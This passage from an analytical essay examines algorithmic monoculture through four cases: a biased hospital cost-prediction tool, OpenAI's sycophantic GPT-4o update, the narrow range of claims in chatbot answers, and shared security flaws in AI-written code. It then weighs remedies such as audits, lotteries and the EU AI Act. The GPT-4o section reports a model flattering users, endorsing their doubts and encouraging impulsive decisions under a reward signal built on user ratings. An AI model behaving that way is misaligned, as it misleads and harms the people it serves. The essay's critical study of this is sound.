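| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that compared the three by how well they predicted total cost would have bought the first, although it was the worst at finding sick people.

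Doctors could have corrected some of this, because they saw information on every patient in roughly the top half of the scores and decided whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. These doctors hardly made up for what the software missed, and this is more direct evidence than the forecasting study on whether people do so.

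All the maker's customers probably had the same problem. When the researchers reported their results, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same pattern. But a hospital that switched to another supplier might have gained little. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar ones. Obermeyer and colleagues tested only one of these tools, so bias in the others is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because any accurate forecast of cost will underestimate the needs of people who receive too little care. Shared incentives therefore explain this case better than a shared model does.

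According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software assessed 70 million patients a year, out of 150 to 200 million for the whole market. Far fewer people lost a place, because most patients of any race score too low to qualify. The study did not examine how hospitals chose patients before they had such software, so it cannot show that attention to medical need had declined.

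In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the tool, demanding that the company show the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). Optum had confirmed the researchers' calculations but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

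Meanwhile, the researchers worked with the company, without pay, on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With the original version, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a trial, the new version cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build the change into a later release.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

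On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT users relied on. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

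Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's advantage is:

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

Training favours candour if w is less than a third and flattery if it is more. Increasing w from 0.30 to 0.40 would therefore shift training from candour to flattery for everyone who uses the model.

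OpenAI's automated tests did not catch the problem because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of information as the new training signal, so whatever the signal had encouraged was likely to score well in the trial too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

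Candour was rewarded to some extent. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and the main reward signal gave candour some protection. But another signal, based on users' ratings, rewarded sycophancy, and those users were the people who lost out. Unlike applicants who receive refusal letters, who have no influence on how the drafting software develops, ChatGPT's users had influence through their ratings, but it seems to have made the model worse. A person may rate an answer highly and still be worse off for having received it, and OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

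OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not report in either post how many of them received sycophantic answers.

The cause was clearly in the model and its instructions, since changing them ended the problem. It is less clear that this was a monoculture. ChatGPT is one company's product, so the episode involved one deployment with an enormous number of users rather than many organisations with the same gap. OpenAI's posts contain no information about businesses that had built their own products on its models, or about other developers that train on users' ratings, who could make the same mistake.

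### The range of claims in chatbots' answers

A person who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution sees one answer and cannot tell whether a million other people received the same one. The range of claims across all those answers is therefore closer to an attribute that nobody rewards.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this range in 27 models, of which GPT-5 was the newest. The researchers, from Aalborg University, the University of Copenhagen and elsewhere, chose 155 topics and asked each model about every topic in 200 ways, for example by requesting an essay. They used another language model to break the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and then grouped the claims that meant the same thing. (The news site 24tv.ua mistakenly reports 70 million answers.) For each model and topic, they calculated a diversity score that ecologists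 use to count species:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the claims that belong to group i. The score is the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as varied. Four equal groups score 4, but four groups with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the claims score only about 2.6.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The search results scored about 3,110 on average. Models relying only on their training scored about 940, and giving them extracts from web pages raised this to about 1,600. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621. The search results were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers and more than three times as varied as those of a typical model without web extracts. 24tv.ua says that GPT-5's answers were 18.5% less varied than search, but the scores imply about 16%.

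The gap with search is probably real. The researchers compared the sources at a similar level of completeness, and where they could not, the method understated the variety of the search results. However, the study compares what is available in each source, not what people take from it. Few people read 40 pages on a topic. Someone who reads only the first result may see no more claims than someone who reads one chatbot answer, and everybody who types the same search may see the same first result. Some of the additional claims on web pages may also be wrong or irrelevant, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that variety should be weighed against accuracy and relevance.

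More surprisingly, the study found that newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved the most. If this is right, an attribute can improve even though nobody seems to reward it, which counts against the simplest version of the argument about neglect. Wright and colleagues do not identify the reason. Developers may have been rewarding something else that also increases variety, just as naming the legal ground for a refusal might lead to including the line about appeals.

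The improvement also depends on how one measures variety. When the researchers applied the similarity measure from *Artificial Hivemind* to the same answers, most of the improvement disappeared. They consider that measure too crude for the purpose. For example, it gives a score of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, to a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence that denies it. I would not expect such a measure to detect a change in the range of claims, so the newer method deserves more weight here.

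Size had the opposite effect to age. Large models were less varied than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more. A business that picks the largest model for its accuracy may lose some variety without noticing.

The scores measure variety within one model at a time, so they don't show whether rival models leave out the same claims. Ten models could each repeat a narrow set of claims, but if those sets differed, their users as a group would still encounter a wide range. The study's best evidence of a common gap comes from comparing the models' claims about countries with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English-language edition significantly more than the local-language edition, and the reverse was true for none. Some of this is unsurprising, since the researchers asked their questions in English.

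Whether society has lost anything depends on what chatbots replace. People may lose a good deal if they use a chatbot instead of reading several web pages, but they lose nothing if they use it in addition to search. Giving up that reading resembles replacing an office's clerks with software, and even separate models might cause the same loss.

### The same weaknesses in AI-written code

An office worker who asks a chatbot for a script that sends emails will notice if the emails do not go out, but she will probably not notice if the script also gives an attacker a way in. Nobody tests her script for security, as a software company would test its own code.

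Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, studied this situation with a design much like one that would suit refusal letters. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three requests, each describing what a script should do without mentioning security. They then used another AI tool, Claude Code, to look for weaknesses in the nine scripts. After merging duplicates, they had 17 kinds of weakness, nine of which appeared in code from all three products.

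The study's design makes this weak evidence that changing supplier would not help. Kahn and Hastings told Claude Code to list no more than five weaknesses per script, and the total of 45 means that it listed five every time. The three products were therefore almost certain to look equally insecure. Their code contained 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 kinds of weakness. Three lists of those lengths, drawn at random from the 17, would have about 7.6 kinds in common (17 × 13/17 × 14/17 × 12/17), not far below the nine that the products shared. Chance overlap would be smaller if the full list included weaknesses that none of the scripts had, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. They also ran each request only once and had no scripts by human programmers for comparison.

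Larger studies have found high rates of weakness, but they don't settle whether AI tools fail on the same tasks more often than chance would predict. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that seven tools, given the same 81 requests, each produced vulnerable code at least 73% of the time. At that rate, seven unrelated tools would all fail on about 11% of the requests by chance. The results also depend heavily on the choice of requests, and these covered situations in which well-known weaknesses arise. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined AI-generated code that people had put on the website GitHub, and its software identified no weakness in 87.9% of it. Rates of weakness differed more between programming languages than between AI tools, at 16% to 19% for Python and 3% to 7% for TypeScript. This suggests that the task matters more than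 the supplier, although tools with similar rates may still make different mistakes.

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in eight models and suggests that shared designs or training data are responsible. It also comes closest to showing a decline, because GPT-4o produced vulnerable code more often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 3 models did so more often than its earlier CodeLlama. Developers may have improved what customers notice while security got worse. But CodeLlama, unlike Llama 3, specialized in code, and many other things changed between generations, so the paper treats the pattern only as an association.

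*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that a model often repeats the same flaw when it builds the same feature in different programs. The paper's measure of this repetition reached 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. The patterns of flaws differed between models, so customers of one supplier would tend to share weaknesses that another supplier's customers might avoid. This seems to conflict with Kahn and Hastings' claim that the choice of model makes no difference. I find the evidence for differences more convincing because it comes from repeated flaws and does not depend on a limit of five flaws per script.

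Shared weaknesses may also have reached real software. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined changes to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects. They suggest that shared models spread these passages. They estimated which code AI had written using detection software, which they tested on human code from 2008 to 2010 and on recent AI code. The software may have done well on that test partly by telling old code from new. Programmers have also long copied code from one another, which would produce the same repetition. The researchers found that people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings, which limits the damage even if shared models did spread the insecure passages.

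### How well the four cases fit

| Attribute | Who rewarded it | Most likely cause | Known reach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to medical need | Hospitals, but only through cost | Common incentives | 70 million patients assessed a year | The maker and researchers tested a correction |
| Candour | OpenAI, while users' ratings favoured flattery | One model | Some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
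| Range of claims | Apparently nobody | Unclear | No count | Newer models vary more |
| Security of simple scripts | Not the people who asked for them | Probably both the task and the model | No count | The weaknesses continue |

The medical tool did the most clearly documented harm, but that harm came from a poorly measured goal. Hospitals wanted to find sick patients and paid for a measure that missed many of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete objectives fits this case well. The theory of monoculture adds little, because ten separate tools that predicted cost would probably have failed in the same direction.

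GPT-4o's flattery was a fault in a single product. It shows that one change to a model can weaken an attribute for a huge number of people in a weekend, which could hardly happen if those people used separate systems. But customers did reward this attribute, and no one has shown that the fault extended to rival products.

The range of claims is the clearest example of an attribute that no customer rewards, but it is a weak example of a decline. Code security is the most promising case for further research, because a model repeats the same security flaws and many users never check for them. A convincing study would give the same tasks to several models and some human programmers, and count the weaknesses in their code without capping the number.

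No case therefore demonstrates society-wide weakening of an attribute that nobody rewarded. This offers limited reassurance, because the two cases with the clearest evidence of harm are also the two in which somebody could see it. The hospital had records of its patients' illnesses, and ChatGPT's users could read the flattery. A case involving an attribute that nobody measures, and whose absence nobody can see in a single letter, would be much less likely to appear here.

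## How a shared fault is noticed, repaired and prevented

A manager whose letters never mention appeals is unlikely to discover the omission from her own records. If every other office uses the same model, she can't discover it from their letters either. Sharing a model therefore makes a missing attribute harder to notice, but easier to restore once somebody has noticed it.

### Noticing and repairing

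Suppose 100 offices use separate systems and 30 of them leave out the appeal line. An inspector who compares letters from two offices chosen at random has a 42% chance of seeing one letter with the line and one without. If she compares letters from five offices, her chance of seeing both kinds is 84%. The difference may prompt her to ask which letter is right. If all the offices use one model that omits the line, and none has adapted it, she will see no difference, however many letters she reads.

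A fault is easier to repair when all 30 offices share a model, because the provider can make one change for everybody, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the offices use separate systems, each has to fix its own software, and some will be slow.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture might make faults easier to detect as well as to remove. Under monoculture, hiring outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking, whereas under polyculture they depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Their argument holds for an auditor who already knows what to look for, such as racial discrimination, but not for faults that nobody has thought to check for, because discovering those usually requires a comparison with a different system.

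### Software that stops trying the alternative

A related objection to monoculture, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling, is that a system that always picks the option that looks best learns nothing more about the others. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate on a hiring platform, the platform may stop showing her, and then nobody finds out that she was good.

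In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, 1,000 people arrive one after another, and each chooses between two options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that nobody knows. Everybody starts with the same few results for both options and picks the option with the better average so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results, while under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, Hedden and Raghavan pool all results and check whether the option more likely to succeed has the better average.

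The shared record pointed to the wrong option more often than separate groups did, and more groups did better than fewer. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that this holds over a long enough period, whatever the two probabilities are.

Separate groups of offices can recover from a mistake that a single shared system might never correct, as the refusal letters illustrate. Suppose that a letter succeeds if the applicant doesn't telephone to ask what it means, and that 70% of letters succeed with the appeal line and 50% without it. In a trial of five letters of each kind, by bad luck, only two succeed with the line and three without it, so the software drops the line. As it sends more letters without the line, their success rate settles near 50%. That is still above the 40% recorded for letters with the line, so the software never tries the line again. With ten separate groups, some will probably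 have an early run of bad results without the line. When their average falls below 40%, they go back to the line and learn how well it works.

Several things weaken the objection in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that look slightly worse to learn about them. People who have different tastes or ignore the recommendations also supply information about the neglected option. A shared system could use an algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has little data on, although each user would then sometimes get a choice that looks worse so that later users benefit.

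Competition for candidates also forces some exploration, since firms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms with separate starting information still hired better people than firms that shared limited information, and they learned more about who was good. An ensemble that pooled all the starting information led to better hires than either, and to about as much learning as with separate firms.

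In all these models, however, somebody records whether the choice succeeded. If the offices don't count telephone calls, letters with and without the line score the same, and experiments won't show that the line is useful. Separate systems then help only by keeping both kinds of letter in circulation, so that an outsider could compare what happened to the applicants.

### Who would order the audit?

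One audit of a shared model could cover all 100 offices, but neither the offices nor the provider has much reason to pay for it.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues argue that finding shared faults is a job for regulators, because a single firm can't see its competitors' decisions. Their example is software that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment history. One employer may see nothing wrong with that, but if every employer's software does it, people who stopped work to care for a child or recover from an illness may be unable to find a job. They want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, to collect data on who is rejected across a whole sector. They also want the Federal Trade Commission to consider acting when direct competitors use the same hiring algorithm. As a precedent, they cite lawsuits alleging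 that landlords used one company's rent-pricing software to fix rents.

These agencies look for discrimination and weak competition, which doesn't cover a sentence missing from a refusal letter. An ombudsman or an appeals tribunal would be a more natural auditor of the letters because it hears from applicants. It could ask people who appealed late, or not at all, what they wished the letter had told them, without needing a list of attributes in advance.

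The ombudsman's best remedy would probably be to get the appeal line required by law or by the offices' contracts with their suppliers. The check on wording would then catch its absence, so the line would no longer be an unrewarded attribute. This would restore the line everywhere, whether or not the offices share a model, but someone has to identify the omission first.

### Lotteries

Some researchers would prefer to make the decisions themselves less uniform. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if fairness gives a reason for her to receive it, for instance because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have almost equal claims to one kidney, automatically giving it to the patient with the slightly stronger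 claim treats the other as if she had no claim, whereas a lottery at least gives her a chance of receiving it.

In a weighted lottery, each person's chance is her claim divided by the sum of all the claims. If three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one place, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If several employers each hold their own lottery, the same person is less likely to be rejected by all of them than if every employer applies the same cutoff.

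A lottery gives some places to people with weaker claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if a patient with a weak claim won a lottery against one with a far stronger claim. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the top 125 get places automatically, and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125. In one simulation of this design, the expected benefit to the decision-maker was 2% lower than with a strict cutoff. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

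Another test of lotteries used Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to give help finding work to people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. These people made up 44% of everyone in the data and about 63% of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. A partial lottery lowered the latter share by only 0.8%.

In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and raffled the remaining places among people only some selected. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered the success rate even less, from 64.3% to 64.1%. The loss is small because the models can't reliably distinguish between people near the cutoff.

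Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded by the argument from fairness. They point out that Broome finds it plausible that people with slightly weaker claims should get a chance, but gives no argument for it. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a system with more randomness isn't always closer to the ideal. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, choosing the first is closer to that than tossing a coin.

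Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their argument for randomization, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants. Their argument doesn't apply to the refusal letters either, because the sentence about appeals isn't scarce. Software that included it at random would still leave it out of some letters. That might help an inspector notice the difference between letters, but it would be hard to justify to the applicants who didn't get the sentence.

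### Other routes to the same opportunity

*Algorithmic Pluralism* draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a narrow place people must pass through to reach an opportunity. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on how strictly it controls access. An algorithm that can bar people from most jobs is therefore a more severe bottleneck than one that merely influences a few employers.

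Jain and colleagues distinguish five things that could vary in a system of decisions:

- the components of the algorithms, such as the type of model
- the criteria for judging people
- the process around the algorithm
- the organisations that decide
- the people who get a chance at opportunities they value

They argue that only variety in who gets a chance is necessary, and that other kinds of variety are useful only as a means to it. They imagine a society in which a single algorithm gives a good life to 99% of people and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, but nearly everyone has access to opportunity. Conversely, if ten companies use ten different algorithms that all favour the same small group, the variety of algorithms does not give more people a chance.

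This is a useful test for the letters because it focuses on what applicants receive, not on how many suppliers there are. An applicant could learn about appeals from a leaflet, a government website or an advice centre, which would make the line missing from the letter matter less. But these sources cost money to maintain, and the applicants who most need the information may be the least likely to look for it.

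A leaflet also helps only with omissions that somebody has noticed. A knowledgeable person answering the telephone could help with others, provided that the office doesn't have the same model take the calls instead.

### A second supplier, even a worse one

Most buyers would hesitate to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) calculates when society would gain if some buyers made that choice. It measures concentration by summing the squares of the models' market shares, which gives 1 if everybody uses one model and 0.1 if ten models have equal shares. When the models are equally accurate and errors are correlated among users of the same model, equal shares are best and monoculture is worst.

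When one model is worse, and there are many users, moving a few of them to it reduces society's total loss if:

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / [2(ρr₁ − σ₁₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected errors of the better and the worse model, and ρ measures how closely the errors of one model's users move together. σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two models' errors, and λ is the weight of collective errors relative to individual ones. The rule applies only when the denominator is positive.

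Suppose that r₁ is 1, r₂ is 1.1 and ρ is 0.5. If the models' errors are unrelated, spreading users between them is worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.1, and when λ is 1 the best split gives 43% of users the worse model. If the covariance is 0.4, λ has to exceed 0.5, and if the covariance is 0.5 or more, spreading users never helps. The evidence that rival language models resemble one another therefore matters a great deal in deciding whether to spread users between them.

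Users of the worse model are the ones who lose out, so they have no reason to volunteer. Nobody would set λ for an attribute that nobody measures, either. If the second supplier's letters do contain the appeal line, its customers' applicants benefit, and the other offices have an example to copy. Until they copy it, the omission is less widespread but not fixed. If both suppliers' letters lack the line, some offices are using a worse model and the omission is as widespread as before.

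### Training models that fail on different people

Developers could also try to produce several models that don't share failures. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can do this while keeping every model accurate.

The models in this analysis answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant is qualified. A conjunctive error occurs when all k models are wrong about the same person. The individual monoculture error is the probability that this happens to a particular person, and the expected monoculture error is the average of that probability over everybody. A training method is robust to monoculture if it keeps one of these two errors low while each model remains accurate.

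The simplest way to make the models' errors independent is to train each model on separate data, but three models then need three times as much data.

The second method trains the same program k times on the same data, with fresh random numbers each time. This helps only if the random numbers caused the failure. If the data contain nobody like the applicant, every run will probably fail. Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be "pointwise replicable", meaning that if it keeps its random numbers but is trained on a different sample of data, its answer about any given person changes with probability at most ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in the fertilizer formula.) Such a program's answers depend mostly on its random numbers, so fresh ones give the applicant a new chance.

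Let q be the probability that a single run is wrong about her, and suppose that q is below one half. The probability that all k runs are wrong is then at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that all five runs are wrong is at most 0.24%.

This result is mathematically surprising because it gets variety from a requirement of consistency, but it needs a lot of data. The amount a replicable program needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example, whereas training five models on separate data would take only five times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate data are the better choice unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. Even with a fixed amount of data,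 training two models, each on a different half, can produce fewer joint failures than using one model twice.

They also prove that every method needs more data in the worst case. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 100 applicants contains none of them 37% of the time, which leaves the models with no evidence that such people can be qualified. To reduce that chance below 1%, the developer needs a sample of 459.

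Foundation models cause a similar problem. Suppose a foundation model has a 50% chance of suiting an applicant. Systems built on a model that suits her never fail her, while systems built on one that doesn't each independently fail her 40% of the time. On average, a system fails her 20% of the time, so three systems built on separate foundation models all fail her 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they share one, all three fail her 3.2% of the time (0.5 × 0.4³). Cohen and colleagues warn that repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair a blind spot that comes from the shared model.

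The results are theoretical, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. The bigger difficulty for unrewarded attributes is that these methods learn from right answers. If no letter in the data is marked for explaining appeals, the training method has nothing to correct. The goal is also modest. One correct model out of k counts as a success, so at best these methods make the models fail on different cases. That would help an applicant with three refusals who needs one good letter, but not an applicant who receives only one letter.

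### Audits by position

The hiring vendor's average hid the racial disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found in particular positions. An average could also mislead an auditor of the letters. Even if 92% of all letters explain appeals, the other 8% might be every letter that refuses a parking permit.

The remedy is to check each office and each kind of letter separately, which takes more work. If an office leaves the line out of one letter in ten, a sample of 30 letters will miss the fault about 4% of the time. Sampling 30 letters from each of 100 offices means checking 3,000 letters, and more if each kind of letter needs its own sample. A shared model could reduce this work, but only to the extent that the offices use it in the same way.

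Such an audit shows where the line is missing, and a manager can then restore it with one instruction. But the audit covers only what is on the auditor's list, so it would miss anything else the letters leave out.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the law that comes closest to addressing this problem. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

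The last condition fits a shared gap very well. If a foundation model leaves out the sentence telling people they can appeal, every office that builds on it could inherit the omission. This might also affect the right to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The link with high-impact capabilities is harder to show. A small, old model could leave out the same sentence, so a provider could reasonably argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

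The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties could cover an attribute that no customer rewards, since they don't depend on what customers want. But a provider can assess only a risk that it has thought of, and it is unlikely to report a sentence missing from a model's letters as a serious incident. The Act doesn't require a provider to look for every useful quality that its model has lost.

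The Act partly settles who would order an audit. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a possible systemic risk, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself and require the provider to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepted that the missing line was a systemic risk, a single order could restore the line for every office that hadn't overridden the model's default.

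These duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, enforcement is too new to show whether the Commission would treat a widespread omission as a systemic risk.
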